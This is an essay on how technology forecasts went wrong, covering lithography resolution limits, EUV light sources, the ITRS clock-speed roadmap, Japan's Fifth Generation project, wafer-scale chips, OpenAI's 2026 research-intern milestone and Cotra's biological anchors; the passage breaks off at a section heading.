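Because the formula is sound physics, the answer looked like a law of nature. But the 0.167 depended on what chipmakers wanted from the depth of focus, which is the distance above and below the wafer within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = *k*₂ × wavelength / aperture², with *k*₂ = 0.5

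Around 1980 chipmakers wanted a depth of focus about three times the resolution. With *k*₁ at 1.0, that means

0.5 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × wavelength / aperture.

The wavelength cancels, which leaves an aperture of 0.5/3, or 0.167. The limit therefore depended on the number 3, which described how much focusing error the factories of the day had to allow for. The leading machines of the late 1970s also projected the image with mirrors, and engineers found it very hard to push that design beyond the same aperture. The limit may have looked firmer than it was because two unrelated arguments supported it.

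During the 1980s, lens makers reached an aperture of 0.43, and engineers got *k*₁ down to 0.8 in production and 0.5 under more controlled conditions. *Extreme Lithography* (Diefendorff, 2000), an article in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, gives typical production figures for later machines. The last row of the table uses typical values for a modern immersion machine, in which water between the lens and wafer allows an aperture above 1.

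| Case | *k*₁ | Wavelength (µm) | Aperture | Resolution (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit derived in the late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Better lens only | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Better lens and lower *k*₁ | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Production machines in 2000 | 0.45 | 0.248 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Immersion machine | 0.27 | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.039 |

The result in the third row is five times better than the supposed limit, without any change in wavelength. The fourth row is an even fairer test, because chipmakers were by then mass-producing chips with almost exactly the wavelength the experts had allowed for. The features were nearly eight times smaller than the experts had thought possible.

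Diffraction prevents *k*₁ from falling below 0.25 when a machine prints dense lines in a single exposure. Chipmakers got around this limit by exposing the same layer more than once with different masks. In *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, Flagello, who worked for the lithography company Nikon, reports that factories were printing features a twentieth of the wavelength, or about 10 nanometres (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre), and writes, "Nobody predicted this."

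### Mistaking current performance for a limit

Different groups changed each input to the 1977 calculation. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of breakthroughs in lens design that their Western rivals took years to match. Resist makers and process engineers lowered *k*₁. Chipmakers learned to work with less depth of focus, until leading factories needed a depth of focus only equal to the resolution. Replacing the 3 in the calculation with a 1 raises the aperture cap from 0.167 to 0.50.

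These gains also helped one another. A lower *k*₁ raises the aperture cap, because the machine can print finer lines without losing depth of focus. With *k*₁ at 0.5, even chipmakers who insisted on the old ratio of three to one could have used an aperture of 0.33. In absolute terms, though, factories had to become much more precise, because the depth of focus is 4.3 micrometres in the first row of the table and only 0.65 in the third.

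Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had led people to take the inputs for granted, which resulted in "levels of current performance being mistaken for absolute limits". An aperture of 0.167 described the lenses and factories of 1977, but people treated it as if physics had set it once it appeared in a physics formula. The value of *k*₁ obscured even more, because it summed up a whole manufacturing process that the experts only partly understood.

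Henderson chose a case in which the limit had already failed, so we can't use the study to estimate how often such limits hold. The study also includes a forecast from 1994, when industry experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.20 micrometres. That implied another technology would replace it at the leading edge within three or four years. By 2000 chipmakers were printing 0.18-micrometre features optically, and the industry expected the next optical machines to reach 0.13 micrometres comfortably.

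The first forecast could have come true for the wrong reason. If everyone had stopped investing in lenses because they expected X-rays to replace optical lithography, the optical method would have stalled near 1.44 micrometres. Historians could then have plausibly but wrongly blamed the wavelength of light.

### The expected heir

Companies first invested in X-ray and electron-beam lithography before 1970. In 1982 a trade magazine called X-ray lithography "Optical's Heir". IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on it. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, which would have been about enough to beat optical lithography if the 1.44-micrometre limit had held. By 1994 an X-ray machine had to print features of about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying.

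X-ray lithography also had its own difficulties. An optical lens shrinks the image, so the pattern on the mask can be five times larger than the pattern on the chip. X-ray masks had to be the same size as the final pattern, required new materials, and were fragile. Sufficiently powerful X-ray sources were almost prohibitively expensive. Forecasters were too pessimistic about optical lithography and too optimistic about X-rays because they compared the two on wavelength, where X-rays were sure to win, and paid too little attention to the parts that nobody had yet built.

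In 1997 the industry consortium SEMATECH listed five candidates to succeed optical lithography, with X-rays still among them. It considered extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints with light at a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, the least likely to succeed, but EUV won. That same year, Intel and two other chipmakers set up a company to sponsor EUV under a $250 million agreement with US national laboratories. By June 2000, when Diefendorff wrote about the project, EUV was in the lead, with a projection system using electrons close behind. SEMATECH's ranking may have been a reasonable judgement of EUV as it stood before that funding.

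### EUV and the 250-watt light source

In the late 1990s the industry expected EUV to be ready for the chips that Intel planned for about 2005 or 2006, according to Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014). In 2000 the partners scheduled the first production machines for late 2005. The first commercial electronics made with EUV went on sale in 2019, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. All of the most advanced AI chips now depend on EUV.

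The main cause of the delay was the light source. Every material absorbs EUV light, including air, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The best mirrors reflect about 70% of the light. The prototype Diefendorff described had seven such mirrors, counting the mask, so only about 8% of the light (0.7⁷) would reach the wafer. The source therefore has to be very bright, because a dim one takes longer to print each wafer and the expensive machine then earns too little.

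The prototype fired a 1,700-watt laser at a jet of xenon gas. This produced about 10 watts of usable EUV light, of which about 1 watt reached the mask. The scientists predicted that a machine of this design would print about ten wafers an hour, while optical machines at the time printed about eighty. They expected to close the gap with a brighter source, better mirrors and a more sensitive resist.

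The scientists saw "no remaining showstoppers" to getting the prototype to work. Diefendorff listed problems that still had to be solved before it could become a factory machine, including the size of the laser, the short life of the mirrors nearest the source, and defects in the masks, which engineers still had to reduce a hundredfold. Even so, he judged that most of the technical problems had been solved and that the debate was moving on to cost. He thought EUV would probably win, and he was right.

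If printing speed rises in proportion to source power and nothing else improves, printing 80 wafers an hour would have required about 80 watts. The target later became 250 watts. By then chipmakers wanted faster printing, and Nanowerk puts the minimum for sustained production at 100 to 125 wafers an hour. X-ray lithography had faced the same problem when its competitor kept improving while customers waited.

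*EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* (IEEE Spectrum, around 2016) covers the later forecasts by ASML, the Dutch company that became the only supplier of EUV machines.

| When | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | First production machines in late 2005 | First products on sale in 2019 | Diefendorff |
| Before 2013 | 250 watts in 2013 | 55 watts that year | IEEE Spectrum |
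| April 2014 | Ready in two years | First products on sale in 2019 | Nanowerk |
| About 2016 | In high-volume manufacturing around 2018 | First products on sale in 2019 | IEEE Spectrum |

Accounts disagree about how bright the lamps were. Cymer, the company developing the lamp, announced the 55-watt figure. A year later, a Nanowerk writer put the real figure at 10 to 15 watts and dismissed higher claims. He ran a firm specialising in a rival printing method, so he was hardly neutral, but a record announced at a conference can easily be higher than what a machine delivers daily in a factory. Either way, ASML was far below 250 watts, and industry and governments had by then spent some $15–20 billion on EUV.

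The sources that finally worked release 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum and vaporise each one with a laser. Much of the improvement came from first hitting each droplet with a weak pulse, which flattens it so that the main pulse strikes more of the tin. Cymer presented early results in 2011, but engineers needed years of modelling and experiment to understand the physics well enough to use the technique. By about 2016, the sources had reached 200 watts.

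That explains why the last forecast in the table was much better than the first. In 2000 the source had to become many times brighter, and nobody knew how to do it. By 2016 it had to become only 25% brighter, using a method that already worked. The machines were still running only 70–80% of the time, against a goal of 95% for optical machines, but that gap was also modest.

The lithography specialist Chris Mack once bet his Lotus sports car against EUV. Around 2016 he was still warning that it might arrive too late for anyone to use, because he thought chipmakers had only a few generations of shrinking left. But he also thought EUV might have time to catch up if progress in chips slowed.

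### The clock-speed roadmap

From 1998 the chip industry published a shared plan covering the next fifteen years, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). For the 2001 edition, 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States set target dates for hundreds of quantities, including clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Over the next decade, the ITRS repeatedly had to lower the growth rate it projected for clock frequency.

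Clock frequency had been doubling with each generation of chips, according to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), or rising 41% a year if a generation lasts two years. Faster transistors supplied a factor of about 1.4 per generation, and designers supplied another 1.4 by splitting the processor's work into shorter steps. The roadmap's design group saw that the second method was nearing its limit, because a step can become too short to do anything useful. From the middle of the decade, it planned for clock speeds to rise only as fast as transistors improved, or about 17% a year.

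ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) still projected that clock frequency would rise from 1.7 gigahertz (billions of steps a second) in 2001 to 19.3 in 2013 and 28.8 in 2016. Growth over the whole period averages 21% a year because the old, faster rate continues for the first few years. ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) put high-performance processors at 5.5 gigahertz in 2013 and expected growth of 4% a year.

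Heat was what stopped the increase. The power that a chip uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance, times the square of the voltage, times the clock frequency. Under ideal scaling, each generation of transistors has 0.7 times the capacitance of the last, 0.7 times the voltage and 1.4 times the frequency. Each transistor then uses

0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 = 0.48

times as much power as before. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square centimetre hardly changes. In practice, chipmakers had been cutting the voltage only to 0.85 times its previous value while doubling the frequency:

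0.7 × 0.85² × 2 = 1.01

Each transistor used as much power as the one it replaced, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square centimetre doubled every generation.

Chipmakers could not just keep cutting the voltage, because a transistor that works at a lower voltage has to switch on more easily, which makes it leak more current when it is off. Robert Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out this exception to the rules for shrinking transistors in the 1974 paper that set out those rules.

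The 2001 ITRS also warned about heat, projecting that processors built by existing methods would exceed the power limits of their packaging more than twentyfold by the end of the roadmap. But it did not list power among its three reasons for slower growth in clock speed. Its summary tables raised the allowed power of a high-performance chip from 130 watts in 2001 to 288 watts in 2016, which made sense only if customers would keep paying for more cooling.

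In *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, Kahng describes how the design group, which he co-chaired, accepted in 2007 that the market had settled on a limit of 130 watts per chip. The group cut its projected growth in clock speed to 8% a year. The transistor specialists then found that even the transistors in their own reduced plans would leak too much current, and projected growth fell to 4%.

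### What each forecast got wrong

| Forecast | Error | What the forecasters held fixed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Optical lithography stops at 1.44 µm | Too pessimistic | Held fixed the aperture, *k*₁ and the depth of focus that factories needed |
| EUV in production by 2005–06 | Too optimistic | Assumed a much brighter source would arrive on time, and held fixed the speed that customers would demand |
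| Clock speed of 28.8 GHz in 2016 | Too optimistic | Left the power limit out of the clock-speed model, and let allowed power double |

The pessimists assumed that factors people could improve would stay fixed. Resolution depends on several factors multiplied together, so progress on any one of them was enough to beat the forecast, and lens makers, resist chemists and factory engineers were all working to improve it at once. EUV was closer to a system in which every part had to work. Excellent mirrors were of little use to a factory until the light source was bright enough, and after that the masks, resists and reliability still needed work.

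The clock-speed forecast is a different kind of mistake, because the missing fact was in the same set of documents. The estimate of how short a step could be may well have been correct for the circuits, but a processor also has to stay cool at a price customers will pay. Checking the clock table against the power warning would have exposed the conflict in 2001.

Three famous errors can't show which kind is more common, but they suggest questioning a forecast by listing its inputs and asking who is trying to change each one and what they would need to succeed. This would have drawn attention to the 3 in the aperture calculation in 1977 and to the 10 watts in 2000.

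### Targets as well as predictions

A good objection to scoring the roadmap this way is that the ITRS wrote it partly to coordinate hundreds of companies, so that new lithography machines, resists and design software would be ready together. A target can be useful for that even if it is unlikely to be met on time. The ITRS said in 2001 that it had drawn up the roadmap "in the spirit of a challenge", and that treating every number as sure to happen would be a serious mistake. Its overall targets were deliberately ambitious, to offset the specialist groups' tendency to be conservative.

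Kahng gives the clearest evidence that the clock figures were not honest estimates. When the group chose 8% annual growth in 2007, real products' clock speeds were already visibly flattening. The members felt that forecasting no growth would stall improvements in circuits and transistors that other kinds of chip needed. To keep projected power constant, they had to add what Kahng calls a "magic" 5% yearly reduction in how often the chip's circuits switch.

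So the objection is a good defence of the experts' knowledge but a weaker one of the roadmap, because the ITRS also described its dates as best current estimates and people planned around them. The clock target determined how fast transistors had to become, which pushed engineers towards thinner, leakier designs for the sake of speeds that processors were never going to reach. When the design group lowered the target in 2007, the transistor specialists could cut their own target for yearly improvement from 17% to 13%, and the leakage problem became easier.

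Coordination also makes the roadmap's successes hard to interpret. If every supplier aims for the same date and meets it, the date was accurate partly because it was in the roadmap. A newcomer without that influence over suppliers should not expect its own dates to be as accurate.

The ITRS did try to separate ambition from confidence. It coloured a target white if the industry had a solution and was refining it, yellow if the industry knew of a solution, and red if it knew of none that could be manufactured. The colours were more informative than a date alone, but a reader could not tell whether red meant a 50% or a 5% chance of meeting the target. Red covered both the opinion that the industry would meet the target, perhaps late, and the opinion that it never would. If the ITRS had published a probability with each target, companies could have coordinated on the target and used the probability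 to plan their budgets.

### The end of Moore's law and the latest dates

The 1999 edition of the ITRS had so many red targets that it warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition said the industry might reach the wall as early as 2003. These warnings were an official version of the familiar forecast that Moore's law was about to end.

Chipmakers got past the wall largely with ideas that were already in the roadmap. In 2001 the ITRS expected that some chips would need a new insulating material in their transistors by around 2005, and Intel began selling processors with one in 2007. By the time of ITRS (2013), that material was in wide use, along with strained silicon and transistors with more than one gate. The experts had named the solutions quite well. People who read the red cells as a prediction of failure mistook problems with no known solution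 yet for impossible ones, much as the pessimists of 1977 had done with lenses.

But some of what people meant by Moore's law did end. Clock speeds stopped growing rapidly in the 2000s. Transistor density kept growing, but ITRS found that since 2007 it had risen by a factor of only 1.6 per generation in real products, instead of the traditional 2, which over three generations is a factor of about 4 instead of 8. Over the same period, lithography kept producing finer lines on schedule. Someone who predicted in 2000 that Moore's law would end by 2013 could therefore claim to be right about speed and partly right about density, but was wrong about line width.

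The 2013 roadmap expected shrinking in two dimensions to reach fundamental limits towards 2028, after which chipmakers would stack layers of transistors. That forecast is still open, but others have come due:

- **Wafer size.** In 2001 the ITRS planned for factories to move from wafers 300 millimetres across to 450 millimetres in 2013. They still use 300.
- **Clock speed.** Growth of 4% a year from 5.5 gigahertz gives 8.5 in 2024. Intel's fastest desktop processor that year peaked at 6.2, so even the final, much reduced rate was too high.
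- **The next EUV machine.** The 2013 roadmap expected that an EUV machine with an aperture of 0.5 or more would need either eight mirrors or six with a hole in the middle of the light path, and listed this as a challenge for 2021–2028. ASML began shipping a machine with an aperture of 0.55 and a central hole in December 2023.

The last full ITRS edition was for 2015, and the most closely watched dates now come from individual companies, which usually forecast only a few years ahead. In 2022 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned to start producing its "2-nanometre" chips in 2025, and it began volume production in the last quarter of that year. Intel said in 2022 that its competing process, 18A, would be ready for manufacturing in the second half of 2024, and it reached high-volume production about a year later. These errors are much smaller than those for EUV, as one would expect when companies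 forecast work already under way in their own laboratories.

The companies also have more room to declare success than the old roadmap did. The 2001 edition tied each generation's name to a distance that outsiders could measure on a memory chip with a good microscope. IEEE Spectrum describes today's generation names as only a vague indicator, and no important part of a "2-nanometre" transistor is 2 nanometres long. TSMC's date is easy to check, but TSMC itself decided which chip to give the name to.

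## Development programmes that set dated technical targets

Governments and start-ups sometimes set target dates for machines much further from production than TSMC's and Intel's latest chips were, then spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to meet them. They may miss a target, meet it, or meet it when nobody wants the result any more.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, in which about a hundred committee members spent three years planning it. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.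 They wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule.

Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* gives a target of 30,000 inferences a second for the Fifth Generation project's first machine, due in December 1983. The target range for the final prototype started at more than 3,000 times that speed. The planners also hoped for computers that people could talk to and a program that would translate between Japanese and English with 90% accuracy.

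| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | About 100 million |
| A prototype with 1,000 processors | 64 by 1989, and 512 in the largest machine of 1992 |
| Completion in ten years | Eleven years |
| Conversation with users | No longer the main goal by 1989 |

The speed figure comes from Tarnlund in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, who added that "these LIPS [logical inferences per second] may not quite be the original LIPS". The researchers had changed programming languages during the project, so an inference in 1992 probably did not do the same work as an inference in 1982.

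The researchers changed programming languages because of a problem the plan had not allowed for. Getting raw speed from many processors had looked like the hard part. They began with Prolog, which tries one rule after another and backs up when a rule fails. According to Furukawa's account, Prolog had a serious flaw because it could not express several processes running at once, although the whole project depended on parallel machines. The team eventually designed a new language that commits to a rule once it has chosen it. This worked, and Furukawa considered it the project's most important achievement. But because the new language never backs up, it lost Prolog's automatic search through the alternatives, which was much of Prolog's appeal for AI.

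Making the machines intelligent proved even harder. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) reported that when the project showed a 16-processor machine in the United States that year, its leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they originally expected. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said the main goal was now parallel processing, not language comprehension, and that progress by this standard was very satisfactory.

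By the time the speed target was within reach, few customers cared about it. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that a standard workstation with a good compiler could run logic programs about as well as one of the project's special processors. A *New York Times* story of June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, concluded that the project's path had seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with the industry's direction ten years later. MITI offered the software free to anyone, but most of it needed the project's own machines. MITI then funded two more years of work, partly to move the software onto ordinary Unix computers.

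Gaines's paper, written in the project's early years, helps explain how competent planners picked the wrong bottleneck. Gaines argued that chipmakers would soon produce more chips than professional users could absorb. Only consumers could buy the rest, so computers had to become easy enough for anybody to use, which Gaines thought would require speech, vision and stored expertise. Consumers did buy the chips, as the planners had expected, but windows, icons and a mouse made computers easy enough to use without AI.

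Observers disagreed about whether the Fifth Generation project had failed. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. A *New York Times* story filed from Tokyo on 4 June 1992 described the project as "fizzling to a close". *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), written by a German computer scientist and bearing the same date, was favourable. Tarnlund called the research superb, but judged it by Fuchi's practical research plan and not by the vision that had excited the world. Both verdicts are defensible, because the plan was about parallel machines and the vision was about intelligence.

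### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

Partly in response to Japan, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Its best-known project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot about the size of a delivery van. DARPA scheduled a series of demonstrations for the vehicle. In the first, in 1985, it was to follow a road at up to 10 kilometres an hour, and in the last, in 1990, it was to drive over a mixture of roads and open country.

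DARPA's planners thought computing power was the hard part. They estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, about 250 to 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that computers of the day managed. The computer also had to be small enough for the vehicle to carry.

The vehicle drove about a kilometre at roughly walking pace in its first demonstration in 1985. In later public runs it covered up to 4.5 kilometres of paved road at up to 10 kilometres an hour, and in 1987 it crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at about 3 kilometres an hour. The engineers found that the difficulty was identifying which part of an image was road. Shadows, mud or a change in the angle of the sun could cause a program that had worked the day before to misidentify the road. DARPA wound the project down in 1988, two years before the demonstration planned for 1990.

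In 1987 a German group showed that the computing estimate could be far off. Ernst Dickmanns's team used a handful of ordinary microprocessors to drive a van at nearly 100 kilometres an hour along an empty motorway. Their program continuously modelled the van's motion and the road's curve, predicted roughly where the edges of the lane would appear, and examined only those small patches of the image. This did not meet DARPA's target, because a smooth, well-marked motorway is much easier to drive on than a desert. But it showed that the computation needed for road-following depended heavily on the method, which the planners had treated as settled.

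DARPA got its cross-country vehicle much later, by offering a prize. In March 2004 no entrant completed more than 12 kilometres of a desert course more than 200 kilometres long. Nineteen months later five vehicles finished a similar course. The winner, from Stanford, relied on laser range-finders, satellite navigation and software that learned from examples of drivable ground. The 1983 schedule had been too optimistic by fifteen years, but the 2004 result did not mean that the task was still decades away.

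The initiative also paid for parallel computers, including the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 simple processors. The machine worked and researchers used it, but its maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt in 1994 as customers moved to computers built from many commercial microprocessors. Customers had abandoned the Fifth Generation's hardware in much the same way.

### Wafer-scale chips: Trilogy and Cerebras

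Chipmakers print many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer, cut them apart and discard the ones with defects. In 1980 Gene Amdahl, an architect of IBM's most successful mainframes, co-founded Trilogy, which raised about $230 million to build a mainframe from giant chips 6.4 centimetres on a side. An ordinary chip then measured about 0.6 centimetres. Signals travel faster within a chip than between chips, so using a few giant chips should have made the computer faster and cheaper.

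The obvious obstacle is defects. If they fall at random with density *D*, the chance that a chip of area *A* has none is

e^(−*AD*).

If there is an average of one defect per square centimetre, an ordinary chip of 0.4 square centimetres has a 67% chance of having no defects. For one of Trilogy's chips, at 40 square centimetres, the chance is about four in a billion billion. Amdahl's engineers understood this and built three copies of each circuit so that two good copies could override a bad one, but the yield was still too low to be usable. The layers of wiring that connected the chips also tended to peel apart, a storm damaged the factory during construction, and the company's president died. Trilogy gave up on the computer in 1984.

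In 2019 the Californian company Cerebras announced an AI chip of 462 square centimetres, more than eleven times the area of Trilogy's. Manufacturing had become far cleaner by then, but at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of that size still has about 46 defects on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10²⁰. Cerebras had worse odds of making a flawless chip than Trilogy did, but it designed one that could work with defects. A defect usually disables one of the chip's many tiny processing cores, and the connections between cores route around it. The 2024 version has about 970,000 cores, of which customers get 900,000, so there are about 70,000 spares to cover an average of about 46 defects.

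Power and packaging needed new solutions as well:

- **Wiring.** The manufacturer, TSMC, learned to print connections across the narrow gaps where a saw would normally cut the chips apart.
- **Power.** The first version used about 15 kilowatts. At less than one volt, that is more than 15,000 amps, and much of the voltage would be lost on the way in from the edges. Cerebras feeds current straight through the circuit board into the face of the chip, and cools the other face with a water-cooled plate.
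- **Heat expansion.** A circuit board expands more than silicon when it warms up, which would crack rigid joints over such a distance. Cerebras put a flexible connecting layer between the two.

Customers' workloads had also changed. A mainframe processor contains many different circuits, each needing its own backup, whereas a neural network can run on hundreds of thousands of identical cores, any of which can replace another. Memory has the same advantage, and the British company Anamartic was selling memory on whole wafers by 1989, five years after Trilogy gave up.

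Trilogy's failure was therefore good evidence against building a mainframe on giant chips in 1984, but weak evidence against wafer-scale chips in general. An investor in 1990 would have been right to refuse to fund a second Trilogy, but wrong to dismiss the whole idea as impossible and never check again whether defect rates, circuits or customers had changed. Cerebras's chip does not show that Amdahl's schedule was realistic, because it arrived 35 years after Trilogy abandoned its own. By then, microprocessors had taken over most of the work that companies once did on mainframes. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, to be delivered through 2028.

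### Photonic and analogue AI chips

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and two kinds of unconventional chip do this arithmetic through physical effects. A photonic chip passes light through tiny adjustable components that scale its strength. An analogue in-memory chip stores each number as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The current through the cell is the voltage times that conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add together.

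The multiplication is fast and uses little energy, which makes the early demonstrations impressive. The hard parts are converting the answers back into digital form, which takes energy and space, and keeping them accurate despite noise and drift.

In 2020 the American company Lightmatter expected to have a photonic AI processor on sale the following year. In 2025 it published results from one that ran standard neural networks almost as accurately as a digital chip, but by then its main business was using light to carry data between chips. The German company Q.ANT delivered a photonic processor for evaluation to a supercomputing centre near Munich in 2025. Mythic, which makes analogue chips, announced its first processor in 2020, ran out of money in 2022, and in December 2025 raised $125 million for another attempt. EnCharge AI, another analogue chip company, announced a chip for laptops and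 workstations in 2025.

None of these companies has taken a noticeable share of AI computing from digital chips. Meanwhile, designers of digital AI chips found that neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, and moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, which saves a great deal of energy. Analogue designers had expected that same tolerance to give their chips an advantage. Given Trilogy's example, these missed dates are weak evidence about whether such chips will work in the 2030s, but they are a reason to trust the next announced date less.

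### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

People remember the Fifth Generation and Trilogy because they achieved so little after so much money and publicity, and they remember Cerebras because it succeeded where others had failed. Programmes that meet modest targets get little attention. The share of misses among the cases here therefore doesn't show how often dated targets fail in general. That share also depends on the year of the count, since EUV lithography would be a failure in some years and a success in others.

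As with the chip roadmap, the targets are poor evidence of what the experts believed. MITI had to negotiate the Fifth Generation's budget with the finance ministry every year, which is easier with a bold goal. Creative Computing (1984) quotes the Japanese plan's claim that the project would "provide our country with bargaining power". A start-up seeking $230 million has a similar incentive. Gaines noted at the time that planners of such programmes forecast both what will happen (predictive forecasting) and what ought to happen (normative forecasting). Without the same people's private probability estimates, nobody can tell how much of a miss was error and how much was salesmanship. The cases are more useful for showing how particular judgements went wrong, such as by assuming that a method would not change or that a rival would not improve.

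### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI said it was on track for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, points out that OpenAI announced these targets on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. The Information gives the date for the second target as March 2028 and remarks on how specific the prediction was.

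OpenAI announced that it had met the first target on 6 September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier described a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. The length of the tasks had therefore not changed, but the amount of supervision may have. In March, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had described the goal as an "autonomous" intern that could take on a few specific research problems "by itself".

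That difference matters because the agents still needed help. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The forecasting site FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied a stricter version of the milestone, which required an autonomous system. Unusually for a forecast, the event had already happened, and the uncertainty was entirely about the milestone's wording.

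Two months later the company published OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with estimates of how often its agents finished delegated research tasks unaided. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

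This is very fast progress, though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, and OpenAI's data cannot separate the two. Success also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

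The definition of an intern includes no success rate, so these figures can't settle whether the models meet it. Longer tasks had lower success rates in both months, so the unaided rate for work lasting several days was probably below 35%. But human interns also need direction and often fail. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information before the deadline that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. In a survey of 101 people for the November publication, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. OpenAI has a good case for calling its models interns in the ordinary sense of the word, but a weaker one for calling them "autonomous" interns.

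Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the target, decided what would count as reaching it and did all the measuring. Some of the measurements also concern effort rather than results. OpenAI said in September that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

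Outside evaluators can help, though the company still controls what they can publish. The evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It found that progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times as fast as the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

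In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company gains from announcing that it has reached a goal, but may face new costs or restrictions if it announces that it has reached a danger threshold, even when both depend on much the same ability.

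The March 2028 target will be harder to judge. The Decoder described the planned system as able to independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. In September 2026 OpenAI described a system that would work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. A system could meet the newer description and fall well short of the older one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also getting harder as models improve. OpenAI could avoid another argument about wording by publishing, well before the date, the rules for selecting test tasks, the required success rate and the amount of human help allowed, and by letting an outside group run the test.

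## Forecasts built from trends in compute, cost and algorithms

A company's target date reflects both what it expects and what it hopes to achieve. Some forecasters try to avoid this by calculating a date instead of asking anyone for one. They measure the inputs to AI progress, estimate how fast each is growing, and work out when the total will be large enough. The result still depends on judgement, but other people can check each input separately.

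### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She multiplied three quantities:

effective computation = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

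An operation is one addition or multiplication. Algorithmic efficiency is one of the factors multiplied together because halving the computation needed for the same performance helps a developer as much as doubling the number of chips.

Cotra then needed an estimate of how much computation would be enough. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used several guesses from biology, called "biological anchors", including the computing power of the human brain, the information in the human genome, and all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She weighted and combined them, and arrived at a median date of 2050. The research group Epoch AI later built a model with the same structure but a different estimate of the computation needed.

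If growth is steady, the waiting time is

years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) / log(yearly growth factor).

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, describes the gap in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. If effective computation grows 4.7-fold a year, crossing that gap takes 18 years. At 10.8-fold a year it takes less than 12. (Cotra's date was later than either because she expected growth in spending to slow down.)

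### The input that failed

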